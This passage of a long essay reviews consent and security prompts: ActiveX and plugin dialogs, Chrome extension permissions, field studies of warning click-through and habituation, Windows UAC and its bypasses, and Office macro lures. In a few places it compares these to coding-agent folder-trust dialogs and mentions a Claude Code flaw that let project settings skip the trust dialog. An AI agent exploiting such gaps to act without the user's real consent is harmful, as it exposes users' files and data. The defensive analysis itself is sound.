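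### From install prompts to the end of plugins

Microsoft's ActiveX, introduced in 1996, required the broadest grant of trust. An ActiveX control was an ordinary Windows program that a web page could ask Internet Explorer to install, and once running it could do anything the user's account could. Before installing it, the browser showed a dialog with the publisher's name, backed by a digital signature, and a checkbox for trusting everything from that publisher in future. The signature showed who had signed the program and that nobody had altered it since, but not what the program would do. Microsoft added a very similar prompt to Visual Studio Code in 2021, asking users whether they trusted a folder's authors.

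Java and Flash looked safer because they restricted web content, but both were large programs with wide access to the machine, and attackers kept finding bugs that let a web page use that access. An unsigned Java applet ran in a sandbox that kept it away from the user's files, and only a signed applet could leave it, with the user's agreement. Flash kept web content away from most of the disk and asked separately before a site could use the camera or microphone. But someone who installed Flash to watch videos exposed her computer to every page that could exploit its bugs, without seeing any prompt about that risk.

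In 2004 Microsoft replaced the ActiveX pop-up with a bar at the top of the page, which visitors had to click before they could install anything. Visitors who did nothing now stayed safe, but clicking the bar led to the same question about the publisher.

Click-to-play, which browsers adopted in the early 2010s, let visitors decide whether to run a particular item on a page instead of having to judge a software company. They could often decide sensibly because they knew, for example, whether they had come to watch a video. The browser showed a grey box in place of the plugin content and ran the content only if the visitor clicked it. Firefox made this the default for Java in late 2013. Click-to-play also stopped pages from attacking a plugin through content too small to see. But after the click, the plugin had the same access to the machine as it had before click-to-play, so one click on a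 malicious item could still do just as much damage.

Browser makers then stopped asking users whether to trust plugins, because they dropped support for the plugins themselves. Microsoft left ActiveX out of its Edge browser in 2015, the same year Google dropped the old plugin interface from Chrome. Firefox dropped every plugin except Flash in 2017, and Adobe ended support for Flash at the end of 2020. By then browsers could play video and run games in their own sandboxes, and they prompted users separately, site by site, for the few powers that most pages don't need, such as camera access.

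Web video therefore turned out not to need a plugin with wide access to the machine, though developing an alternative took years of engineering. Removing the plugin also broke old games and business systems, including for people who understood the risk and would have accepted it.

As a request for consent, the ActiveX prompt was weakest on disclosure and scope. It named a company, but visitors needed to know what the program would be able to do, and their permission covered anything it might later do. They could refuse, but they would lose access to the content. To withdraw permission, they had to uninstall the control, and the list of publishers they had agreed to always trust was deep in the browser's settings, where few people would look.

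### Extensions that can read every site

Extensions, small programs that add features to a browser, outlived plugins. Many need to see the pages a user visits. When someone installs one of these in Chrome, the dialog warns that it can "Read and change all your data on all websites". This warning is short, true and more informative than most of the agent dialogs described earlier. An ad blocker needs nearly all of this access, but a developer may request the same permission for a tool that needs hardly any, such as one that changes the colours on a single news site. Chrome then shows the same warning, and the user must accept access to her bank and her mail or go without the tool.

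In October 2018 Google began letting Chrome users limit an extension to chosen sites, or to pages where they click its icon. This separates the bundled permissions much as the programmer in the renaming example would have wanted. But users can do this only after installation, in a menu they have to find, and an extension that requests access to every site normally has it until they change the setting. Developers can avoid the problem by requesting access only to the page where the user clicks the extension's icon, in which case Chrome shows no warning.

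Chrome also handles added permissions better than folder trust does. If an update adds a permission that requires a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. But a developer can sell an extension, and the buyer inherits its permissions without having to ask the user again. The user probably accepted those permissions with a particular developer in mind, but Chrome enforces only the limits on what the extension can do.

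### What people do at real warnings

Most research on browser prompts concerns warnings about dangerous sites. Malware warnings cover sites that may infect the computer, and phishing warnings cover sites that imitate others to steal passwords. A certificate warning, also called an SSL warning, appears when the browser can't verify a site's identity, which means someone on the network could be impersonating the site or reading the traffic. Clicking past a warning usually gives no software standing permission, so it isn't a trust grant in the full sense. But the situation is very similar, because in both cases a dialog blocks something the person wants and a click dismisses it.

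Early laboratory studies suggested that people ignore these warnings almost automatically. In a 2006 study, 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through a certificate warning without reading it. But caution is hard to measure well in a laboratory. In a later replication, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another study, 53% of all participants clicked through, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

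Akhawe and Felt (2013) avoided this problem in *Alice in Warningland* by recording what people did in their own browsers. They counted 25.4 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users in May and June 2013.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded five of these six warnings most of the time, so people do not always ignore warnings. The sample covers only people who had agreed to share usage data, and Akhawe and Felt suspect that such people are more likely than most to click through dialogs. If so, the true click-through rates are lower. The Firefox certificate figure is the least reliable because it is based on about 11,000 warnings shown to people testing early versions.

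Chrome's 70% is harder to explain. Firefox required three clicks to proceed and Chrome one, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that this mattered much, because about 85% of the people who reached Firefox's last dialog confirmed it. Chrome also blocked some certificate errors outright on important sites such as PayPal, so its users never had the chance to heed a warning there. That could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

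Some of the remaining difference could come from how the browsers handled exceptions. Firefox stored a user's exception for a site by default, whereas Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. If someone meets two sites with faulty certificates, leaves one and visits the other nine times, she clicks through one of two warnings in Firefox, or 50%, and nine of ten in Chrome, or 90%, although she made the same choices in both. A high click-through rate can therefore reflect repeated warnings about the same site rather than carelessness. The rate also doesn't distinguish someone who ignored a warning from someone who read it and had good reason to continue.

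Other measurements better show how much thought users gave their clicks. Of the people who proceeded past Chrome's certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. Few people can read a paragraph about certificates in 1.5 seconds. But Firefox users who opened the dialog for adding an exception unticked the box that would have stored it permanently 21.3% of the time. They wanted to see the site once without trusting it afterward, which is a fairly precise decision about scope.

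Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened the technical details. This is a serious problem for O'Neill's proposal to give people a little accurate information and easy ways to ask for more. The extra information may still be worth offering for the few who want it. But a vendor can't mention a major power only there and count it as disclosed, so the few words a user sees first have to include anything she must know for her consent to be valid.

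Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful. Linux users clicked through Firefox's phishing warnings 34.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Linux gives no protection against phishing, so confidence may explain the higher rate better than knowledge does. This gives makers of coding agents a reason to hesitate before assuming that programmers need less protection from a vague dialog.

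### Redesigning the certificate warning

Google tried to find out how much of the difference between the browsers came from design. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* describes six experimental versions of the warning, which were shown a total of 130,754 times. One closely copied Firefox's warning and raised the share of Chrome users who heeded the warning to 44%. The researchers estimated that design accounted for a third to a half of the difference.

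Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, then wrote a new warning. They wanted people to understand the danger or, failing that, to stay safe. They replaced a technical explanation that the computer didn't trust the issuer of the site's certificate with a warning that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information, such as passwords, messages or credit cards.

They tested understanding with 7,537 answers to one-question surveys. One question asked whether a person who ignored the warning while checking email risked a hacker reading the email or the computer getting malware. With the old text 37.7% chose correctly, and with the new text 49.2%, about the 50% expected from guessing. Another question asked what a hacker could see if someone ignored the warning on Bank of America's site. Only 18% of those who saw the new text picked bank statements, while 65%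 picked everything on a list that included documents on their own computer.

The researchers also tested the warning in Chrome itself in the summer of 2014, giving different versions to different users at random.

| Text | Layout | Warnings heeded |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Each version appeared between 4,000 and 5,000 times. The new text alone raised the share of warnings heeded by 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The new layout added another 26 points. It made the safe choice a bright blue button and moved the link to proceed behind the word "Advanced". When Google released the grey version to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later, so novelty was probably not the main reason.

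This clearly improved safety but did almost nothing for informed choice. Most of the additional people who turned back didn't understand the threat any better. They followed a blue button, just as people follow the preselected "yes" in a coding agent's trust dialog. Felt and colleagues acknowledge that some users may not have found how to proceed, and they call the low comprehension disappointing. The nudge is easier to defend than a preselected "yes", since turning back by mistake only means missing a web page, while proceeding by mistake can expose a password. But the result means that vendors can't treat either a high refusal rate or a high acceptance rate as proof that users understood.

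### How attention fades

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) relies on a theory of habituation in which the brain forms a model of something when a person first sees it, then automatically compares later sightings with that model. If they match, the brain suppresses its response and relies on the model, so the person sees what she expects to see. The response partly recovers after a rest, because the model fades, and it also returns when the thing's appearance changes, because it no longer matches the model.

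In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at warnings and found that habituation had begun by the second exposure, with a sharp drop in activity in the visual processing centres.

Vance and colleagues followed the process for longer, scanning 15 people and tracking their eyes on five consecutive days. Each person saw 40 different warnings four times a day, among other images. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the others kept changing in colour, symbol or movement. People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

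Looking at 260 images in a scanner is very different from using a computer, so the team ran a second experiment on people's own phones. They built an app store, presented it as someone else's, and asked students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. A screen listed each app's permissions before installation. Four permissions were forbidden: charging the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time and selling browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these before starting. The team also warned them in the instructions that they might lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

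The 102 students who took part for at least seven days saw fewer than five permission screens a day. At the start they rejected 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, those whose screen had always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose screen kept changing rejected 76%.

The quiz established that these students knew which permissions were dangerous, and at the end of the study they still rated the dangerous ones 6.0 for worry on a seven-point scale, against 2.0 for the safe ones. They had the facts, understood them, could refuse, and had a reason to, yet many still said yes. A person can understand a risk in general and fail to notice it in the dialog in front of her. Any test of whether she understands a trust grant therefore has to apply at the moment she clicks.

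Habituation may not explain the whole decline. The students installed risky apps and nothing bad happened, so some may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter, and others may just have wanted to finish. But changing how a warning looks gives no new reason to believe it, so the 21-point difference between the groups is probably due to attention. The 11-point fall among students whose screens changed could have any of these causes. Any of them could also explain why testers of coding agents refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

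### When one dialog trains people for another

People dismiss many dialogs, and the habit can spread to certificate warnings. Most Chrome users see at most one certificate warning a month, according to Felt and colleagues, which seems too few to create the habit alone. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Ebert and colleagues, 2023) describes this spread as contamination, meaning that someone who learns to ignore warnings in one setting may do the same in a similar one. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, found that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, even though people can tell them apart if asked. Making warnings look or work differently reduced the effect.

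Much of people's habit of accepting dialogs without reading them may come from licence agreements. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, in a 2 × 2 × 3 design. They recorded who agreed, how long people took and whether they opened the help page. Fewer users agreed when the request was polite, although research in social psychology had suggested that more would. Fewer also agreed when the button labels made clear that they had a choice. Böhme and Köpsell conclude that the more a dialog resembles a licence agreement, the more likely people are to accept it blindly.

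Their explanation includes learned behaviour as well as tired attention. Installing a program has usually meant accepting its licence, so people learned that they had to say "yes" to continue. If more people refuse when a label points to a choice, some of those who accept the usual wording probably didn't realise they could say no, or didn't stop to consider it. People learn the same habit from any product that offers nothing to those who decline, so each trust dialog they accept to make an agent work is practice in accepting the next.

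### Dialogs that force attention

A designer can make people look at an important line they would otherwise skip. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested ways of doing this on people who didn't know they were in a security study. Participants were paid a dollar to review three online games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's site, which showed participants a request before the game.

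In one experiment, participants saw a dialog for installing Silverlight, a real Microsoft plugin, that named the publisher as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". The publisher's name was the only part worth checking, because anyone can call a program Silverlight. Of the 2,277 people who reached this dialog, some saw an ordinary version and others saw versions designed to attract attention. Six of these blocked the install button until the person had waited or done something, such as running the mouse over the publisher's name. Compared with the ordinary dialog, all six reduced installations from the false publisher relative to the real one, and the effect was statistically significant for five. Some people noticed the odd name and installed the program anyway. In pilot tests, people who did so often said that their antivirus software would protect them.

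In another experiment, the site requested permission either to store a cookie or to access "all files and folders in this computer". The second request closely resembles the grants that desktop agents ask for, and no browser game needs that access.

| Dialog | Allowed a cookie | Allowed all files | Allowed all files and couldn't identify the permission afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47 of 82 | 41 of 81 | 34 of 81 |
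| Highlight, then a 5-second wait | 13 of 36 | 10 of 37 | 7 of 37 |
| Highlight, then a 10-second wait | 8 of 34 | 7 of 37 | 3 of 37 |
| User must retype the permission | 7 of 30 | 2 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

When shown an ordinary dialog, people granted access to their whole disk about as readily as they accepted a cookie. The request was in plain English, yet most people who agreed could not pick it out of a list minutes later. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, nearly all of these clicks were effective consent, but few were authorisations.

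The waits reduced both kinds of grant about equally, which suggests that they mostly drove people away. Retyping worked better, since nobody who had typed the words granted the permission without knowing what it was. But it also cut acceptance of the harmless cookie from 57% to 23%, which Faden and Beauchamp would count against it. The groups were small, and of these designs only retyping showed a statistically significant advantage over the ordinary dialog, and only in reducing uninformed grants.

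The researchers also tested whether such designs still work after many repetitions. They asked 872 people to dismiss the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. Halfway through, one line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. When the instruction first appeared, 14% of those with the ordinary dialog followed it, compared with 44% to 74% of those whose dialog made them wait or act.

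This experiment had no group with little practice, so it couldn't show how much repetition had reduced attention. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment with such a group. Among people shown no special design, heavier repetition cut the share who noticed the change to a third. It had no such effect with two designs that required people to interact with the line itself. Although the task was pointless and nothing was at risk, the results agree with the theory, since people can stop noticing a highlighted line but have to see it to retype it.

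Such a dialog might suit a grant that a user makes once, like access to a whole disk. If an agent showed it a hundred times a day, users would find it intolerable and look for a way to turn it off.

### Three causes of a careless yes

*I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, notes that most quantitative studies find people dismiss warnings more often than is desirable, and that researchers attribute this to habituation or misunderstanding. Herley (2009) offers a third explanation in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, which is that people may be right to reject security advice because the effort of following it outweighs the harm it would prevent.

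Ignoring warnings can be reasonable when few of them are real. Suppose that examining a warning properly takes a user 2 units of time and attention, and that proceeding during a real attack does her harm equal to 1,000 units. If examining always reveals an attack, it is worthwhile only when more than one warning in 500 is real. If she understands warnings so poorly that she catches only half of the attacks, the threshold doubles to one in 250, so she has more reason not to examine them.

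The field data partly support Herley. Akhawe and Felt report that malware and phishing warnings are almost never mistaken, whereas a certificate warning often means only that somebody has set up a server badly. In both browsers, users clicked through certificate warnings far more often than the other two kinds. The share of users who clicked through Chrome's malware warnings also varied from week to week, between 11% and 25%. One likely reason is that Chrome blocked a whole page if a single advertisement on it came from a bad address, so users may have seen warnings about sites they knew well and disbelieved them.

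But Google's new layout changed the outcome for about a quarter of warnings, and a person who had weighed the risks wouldn't change her mind because a button was now blue. People's reasons can also be wrong. A well-run bank seldom has a faulty certificate, so a certificate warning on its site is more likely to be real. Yet some participants in earlier studies said that they could safely ignore such a warning because banks have good security. Herley's argument also depends on the stakes. In the renaming example, a check that reliably caught a hostile project would be worth up to 60 to the programmer, so skipping it to save 2 would be a mistake, even though very few projects are hostile.

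Better wording can correct misunderstanding, though so far only a little. In the clearest success, correct answers to a question with two options rose from 38% to 49%, with no measurable effect on what people did. Wording may help more when it describes the specific problem. Chrome named the certificate error in the main text of its warnings, and users proceeded past 82% of warnings about an unknown issuer but only 57% of those about an expired certificate. People may have read the explanation, or they may have become habituated to the unknown-issuer warning, which was by far the most common and the one they clicked past fastest. Böhme and Köpsell found that button labels that make the option to refuse visible can also correct the belief that there is no choice.

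Rewording a warning does very little against habituation, because a habituated person doesn't read the new words. The remedies that worked were changing the warning's appearance, requiring an action and giving people a break from the warning. Rewording also doesn't help when a user rightly believes that nearly every warning is a false alarm. The vendor has to make false alarms rarer, either by removing harmless causes or by remembering what the user has already decided. Firefox remembered users' decisions by storing exceptions. Each exception applied to one site and one certificate, so a user could visit a badly configured site without repeated warnings, but the browser would warn her again if the site later presented a different certificate that failed the check.

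## Administrator prompts in Windows

Microsoft released Windows Vista to the public in January 2007 with a feature called User Account Control (UAC). When a program tries to change the system, UAC stops it and asks the user to approve. This brought security prompts to nearly everyone who bought a new PC. Microsoft later published figures on how often people saw the prompts and how they answered. Its engineers also wanted UAC to make developers write programs that need fewer rights, and for that purpose it hardly mattered whether anyone read the prompts.

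### How a program gets administrator rights

Windows XP made each new account an administrator by default, so any program the user started could change any part of the system. Developers came to depend on this. Even Windows' own date and time control panel did not work well for someone with fewer rights, according to Microsoft's *Why User Account Control?* Telling people to use a less powerful account was therefore impractical. User Account Control (UAC) lets them keep the administrator account but holds back most of its power until a program requests it.

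1. When an administrator signs in, Windows creates two access tokens, which are records of what a program may do. One carries full administrator rights and the other only an ordinary user's rights. The programs she starts normally get the ordinary token.
2. A program that needs to change the whole computer requests *elevation*, which means running with the full token. The triggers in Microsoft's *Understand UAC elevation prompts* include installing a driver, adding a user account, opening the firewall's control panel and copying files into the Windows folder.
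3. Windows dims the screen and shows the prompt on a "secure desktop". Only Windows processes can access this, as Microsoft's *UAC Processes and Interactions* explains, so another program can't cover the prompt or click the button itself.
4. An administrator clicks yes. Someone with a standard account has to supply an administrator's password, PIN or fingerprint, which lets a parent or an IT department keep control.
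5. If the answer is yes, Windows runs the program with the full token.

The password shows who is answering the prompt, but not whether that person understands it. It can also be stolen. Malware can imitate the dimmed screen, but Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* points out that clicking yes on a fake confirmation gives the malware no extra rights. A fake password prompt is more dangerous because the user may type her password into it.

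### What one yes confers

The prompt names one program, but approving it gives that program control of the computer. Microsoft says in its current criteria for fixing security flaws that administrators can turn off security features and uninstall security updates. Any program that the approved one starts inherits its token without another prompt. An installer that only needs to copy a game into the shared programs folder could therefore also add a driver or read other users' files. This bundled grant includes a great deal of surplus authority, and Windows offers the user no smaller one.

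The program keeps its administrator rights only until it closes, but before then it can install a service that starts with full rights whenever the computer starts. The effects of approving a program that runs for two minutes could therefore last as long as the user owns the computer.

### What Microsoft learned from Vista

Users complained about Vista's prompts from the start, and Apple mocked the prompts in a television commercial, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to improve UAC in Windows 7* (2008). Microsoft responded in October 2008 with *User Account Control*, a post on its "Engineering Windows 7" blog. In it, Ben Fathi conceded that the feature was arguably one of the most controversial in Vista and gave figures from customers who had agreed to share data.

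| | Early Vista | Vista in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Different programs and tasks causing prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% |
| Windows components among the 50 most frequent causes | 17 | 29 |

A session runs from sign-in to sign-out, up to 24 hours. People saw fewer prompts in 2008 but did not become more selective. Fathi worried that they were answering out of habit, but most people who see a prompt have just tried to install something and want it to go ahead. One customer complained of having to confirm "what I just told the computer to do".

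Microsoft caused much of the trouble. Windows itself produced about 40% of all prompts, and its share of the most frequent ones grew as other companies fixed their programs. Someone who downloaded a program with Internet Explorer often had to answer the browser's warning and then, immediately, a UAC prompt about the same file.

The dialogs were also hard to understand. In one of Microsoft's laboratory studies, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing the prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. With new designs that showed where the file came from and highlighted verified publishers, 83% could explain why in specific terms. That is a much larger improvement than Google got from rewriting its certificate warning, although Fathi doesn't give the number of participants in Microsoft's study. But a person can know why a prompt has appeared ("I'm installing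 a printer") without knowing how much power the installer will get.

Research outside Microsoft suggests that few people knew the risks of using an administrator account. *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?* (Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov, 2010) combined a user study with interviews of 45 people. All 45 used an administrator account, and 91% were unaware of its risks or the benefits of a more limited one. The researchers judged that 69% did not use UAC correctly. Someone who does not know that administrator rights are dangerous can't understand what she gives a program by approving it, even if the dialog clearly names the program and its publisher.

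### Silent approval in Windows 7

Microsoft promised that people would see the prompts 29% less often in Windows 7, Computerworld reported. It reduced them partly by letting some of its own programs gain administrator rights without asking. By default, Windows 7 asked for consent only for non-Windows programs. This was sensible up to a point, because a user who opens a Windows control panel evidently wants it open, and Microsoft wrote the code.

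But Windows could check only that a program came from Microsoft, not that the user had started it or that nothing else had influenced what it did. In the test version of Windows 7, for example, the control panel for UAC's settings could change them without a prompt. After protests, Microsoft agreed to show a prompt for any attempt to change those settings, as Prince (2009) reported for the technology magazine *eWeek*. Claude Code later had a similar flaw, in which a project's settings could make it skip the trust dialog.

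Fixing that control panel left the general weakness in place. The two halves of an administrator's account shared the same files and settings, so malware with ordinary rights could alter something a trusted Windows program relied on, then use that program to gain full rights without the user seeing anything. *Evolving the Windows User Model* (spoofy, 2025), written by a member of one of Microsoft's security teams, says that automatic elevation introduced "a huge hole in the Windows security model". James Forshaw of Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reported in January 2026 that a public collection listed 81 ways around UAC. Malware regularly uses the known ones, and some still worked on the latest Windows 11.

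It is hard to say how much protection this removed. If Vista users had refused malicious requests only as often as requests in general, the prompts would have stopped about one in nine malicious requests. Users may have refused more of them, since a prompt looks suspicious when the user has done nothing to trigger it. Windows 7 users could set UAC to prompt every time, but Forshaw says few people change the default.

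She could also choose "Never notify". Microsoft's *UAC Architecture* explains that this setting leaves UAC on but automatically approves every request from an administrator and refuses every request from a standard user. Windows therefore treats an administrator's single choice in a settings panel as approval for every program that asks from then on.

### Prompts as pressure on developers

Microsoft calls something a security boundary if it promises to keep attackers from crossing it and normally fixes any flaw that lets them. UAC has never had that status for long. Forshaw says Microsoft downgraded it to a security feature once the weakness of the design became apparent. Softpedia quotes Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, as saying that even the company's security staff wrongly believed UAC guaranteed the barrier between ordinary and elevated programs. In its current criteria,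 Microsoft describes UAC's goal as preventing unwanted system-wide changes "without administrator consent" and says it doesn't intend to fix ways around it. Anthropic, by contrast, does fix flaws in folder trust that let code run before the user accepts the dialog.

A feature that malware can get around may still be worth having if it changes ordinary software. Russinovich wrote in Microsoft's *User Account Control*, an article about Windows 7, that UAC was partly meant to help developers write programs that work with standard rights. The prompts gave developers a reason to do so, because a program that asked for administrator rights every time it started annoyed its customers. Developers could stop the prompts by removing the need for those rights. David Cross, a Microsoft manager who had worked on UAC, told the RSA security conference in April 2008 that the company had put it into Vista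 to annoy users, and said he was serious.

By this measure, a prompt can succeed even if nobody reads it. Suppose a program runs with administrator rights it doesn't need, at an expected loss of 60 to the user, and each prompt takes time and attention worth 2. If she clicks yes without reading, each prompt leaves her 2 worse off. But if her complaints lead the developer to release a version that runs with ordinary rights, she avoids the loss of 60 and the prompts stop. She and every other customer, including those who never complained, come out ahead if the new version arrives before the thirtieth prompt.

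The fall from 775,312 programs to 168,149 suggests that this worked, though Fathi does not say whether the two counts cover periods of equal length, and he notes that people install less software as a computer gets older. Still, a fall of 78% is large, and the number of Vista users was growing at the time, which should have raised the count. Families and companies that used standard accounts benefited most, because programs that used to fail without administrator rights began to work.

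Using prompts to pressure developers has drawbacks. Prompts that users don't read make them more likely to ignore later ones. Some experienced users turned User Account Control (UAC) off, so their annoyance no longer reached developers, and many others blamed Microsoft instead of the developers. Automatic elevation then relieved Microsoft of some of the pressure it still put on other developers, because a Windows component could stop prompting without giving up any rights.

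Using a request for consent this way is also awkward, because the dialog presents the decision as the user's, while part of its purpose is to make her complain to someone else. Microsoft could probably justify this to her, since she eventually gets safer software, but her reflexive clicks are still not informed consent.

### Administrator protection in Windows 11

Microsoft's intended replacement, Administrator protection, separates the user's ordinary account from its administrator rights. The user approves a request through Windows Hello, the system's sign-in by face, fingerprint or PIN. Windows then runs the program under a hidden administrator account with its own files and settings, which ordinary programs can't tamper with. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) says that Windows destroys the administrator token when the program ends and creates a new one for the next request.

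The new feature also removes nearly all automatic elevation. Spoofy expected users to see more prompts than now but far fewer than in Vista. In return, the change removed 23 programs that could elevate themselves silently, and the feature fully or partly blocked all but one of the 79 known bypasses Microsoft tested. Forshaw examined an early version at Microsoft's invitation and found nine new or surviving ways to gain full rights silently, all of which Microsoft fixed.

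Better separation does not make the prompt more informative. Forshaw notes that the program named in a prompt doesn't necessarily correspond to the operation about to take place. Spoofy gives the example of a legitimate program that loads a malicious component from an unprotected folder. The user approves a program she knows without learning about the component, so on O'Neill's account she has not consented to running the component. Forshaw expects malware to keep getting administrator rights by persuading people to accept the prompt.

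In January 2025 Microsoft's team described the feature as a strong security boundary that would eventually become the Windows default. Microsoft released it in an optional update that October, disabled it on 1 December because of a compatibility problem with other software, and began rolling it out again with an update in August 2026. The release notes, Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998* (2026), say that it is off by default and "not classified as a formal security boundary". Even so, Microsoft has registered at least one bypass of it as a vulnerability, and Mondoo's *Windows Administrator Protection Secure Feature Bypass Vulnerability* lists the severity as 7.8. It is unclear how far Microsoft now intends to defend the feature, and most people with Windows 11 still have the older kind of UAC.

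### One program or a whole folder

Giving a program administrator rights and trusting a folder both take one click, but the permissions differ in what they cover and how long they last.

| | Elevating a program | Trusting a folder |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | One program | A location, with everything in it |
| Power conferred | Control of the whole computer | Whatever the user's own account can do |
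| Duration | Until the program closes | Usually until the user withdraws it |
| Code that arrives later | Has to ask, unless an elevated program starts it | Runs under the existing grant |

Elevation does better than folder trust on scope, because the user approves one program that she has usually just started, and on revocation, because the approval expires by itself. Neither does well on disclosure, since the UAC prompt shows who made a program but not what it will do. Refusing is often harder with UAC, because an installer that needs administrator rights may stop, whereas a programmer who declines to trust a folder can at least read the code. Forshaw would have liked Windows to let users grant specific extra access for particular tasks, which would give them an option between full elevation and refusal.

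Folder trust also lacks UAC's effect on developers. In the version of Claude Code that Adversa AI tested, the dialog was the same whether or not a project included its own MCP servers, so developers gained nothing by leaving them out. A dialog like Gemini CLI's, which lists what the project will start, could give careful developers a shorter, less alarming prompt.

UAC does very little to limit an agent. It protects the system, but a program with the ordinary token can usually reach the things most people would least like to lose, such as their documents, mail and saved passwords. An agent can delete a user's photographs or send her files to a stranger without triggering a prompt. If a programmer starts a coding agent in a terminal opened as an administrator, the agent and every command it runs inherit the full token.

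## Macros in Office documents

Word, Excel and other Office applications let an author store a small program, called a macro, inside a document. A macro doesn't need administrator rights to steal the reader's files, and criminals have used macros to attack readers since the 1990s. For most of that time, Microsoft's main defence was to warn readers and let them decide whether to run the macro. In 2022 it removed that choice from the warning for files from the internet.

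### What a macro can do

Most macros are programs in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), a full programming language. Many businesses depend on macros. *The issue with blocking internet macros by default in Office!* (akountourides, 2022) describes a software firm whose clients download reports as Word files. The macros in these files copy a number from one part of the report to another and add a tab for sending the report back to the firm's website.

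A macro can also start other programs and connect to the network. In *Office macro security*, an article for the security company Sophos, Ducklin explains that a macro can do almost anything an ordinary program can, and that its author can make it run as soon as someone opens the document. The firm's macros need access to only one document and one website, so the rest of this power is surplus authority.

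The first macro virus, Concept, appeared in late 1995. *That didn't last!* (Ducklin, 2022) reports that Microsoft called it a "prank macro". Early macro viruses could copy themselves into every document on a computer. Microsoft later made this harder, but criminals could still prepare a harmful file and email it to each victim.

### The "Enable Content" button

The warning in Office 97 made it fairly clear that macros could harm the computer, according to the Software Engineering Institute's *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros* (2016). Later warnings were less informative. By Office 2010, the message was "Macros have been disabled", beside a button labelled "Enable Content". *How to Design Security Warning Messages to Protect Users* criticises this wording because people without technical training may not realise that "content" includes code.

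A reader who didn't click "Enable Content" could still read and edit the document, but couldn't use the disabled features. Clicking the button enabled all of them and let macros run with the reader's own privileges. The label described the benefit but not the risk, so a reader who wanted a macro to copy a number across a report could grant far more access than she knew.

The click also made the file a "trusted document". Microsoft's *Trusted documents* says that Office opens such a file without a prompt, even if someone has since added or changed macros. The prompt returns only if the file has moved. On a shared drive, a colleague or an intruder could therefore replace the code that the reader agreed to run. She can withdraw her trust, but the setting for this clears every trusted document at once.

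A user can also make a whole folder a "trusted location". Microsoft's *Trusted Locations for Office files* explains that all macros in files there run without notice, and that the files skip other security checks. Microsoft advises against trusting a folder as broad as My Documents. As with folder trust in a coding tool, the trust extends to files added later.

### How attackers got readers to click

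Attackers needed users to click the button that enables content, so they designed documents to persuade them. In *Analysis and Correlation of Visual Evidence in Campaigns of Malicious Office Documents* (2021), Casino, Totosis and colleagues examined 11,131 malicious files from 16 malware families. A victim typically saw only an image. Some images imitated an Office error message, and others showed a blurred page that seemed to be the real document, with instructions to enable content to see it. Ducklin adds that attackers often drew an arrow pointing to the button.

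These lures were believable because some legitimate documents don't work without macros. Casino and colleagues also collected 890 harmless files that used macros or a similar feature, and found ten images in them that directly suggested enabling macros, so readers couldn't treat such a request as proof of an attack. Microsoft's warning didn't explain what the code would do, which let attackers supply a false explanation. A reader who clicked yes because she believed that explanation had not given informed consent.

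Most malicious documents seem to have relied on this permission. *An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019) counted 1,370 malicious documents in its data but only 158 samples that used a publicly known software flaw. At least 88% of the documents therefore did not use a known flaw to bypass the reader's permission, though some may have used unreported flaws.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested how often employees fall for such emails. Over 15 months, a large company sent eight fake attacks to each of 14,733 employees. Five linked to a fake website, which usually asked for a password, and three carried a document with macros. A quarter of the employees entered a password, enabled macros or did something equally dangerous at least once. The company randomly assigned employees to see no warning above these emails, a short one, or a detailed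 one listing what looked suspicious.

| Warning above the email | Dangerous actions | Approximate share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,994 | 7.6% |
| Short | 998 | 2.5% |
| Detailed | 893 | 2.3% |

The short warning prevented about two-thirds of the mistakes, and the difference between the short and detailed warnings could be due to chance. A warning that works well for one reader may still protect a company poorly, because an attacker can write to many people and needs only one of them to make a mistake. If each of 100 employees has a 2.5% chance of falling for an email, and their chances are independent, the attacker has about a 92% chance of fooling at least one. The published totals combine passwords and macros, so the rate for macros alone may differ.

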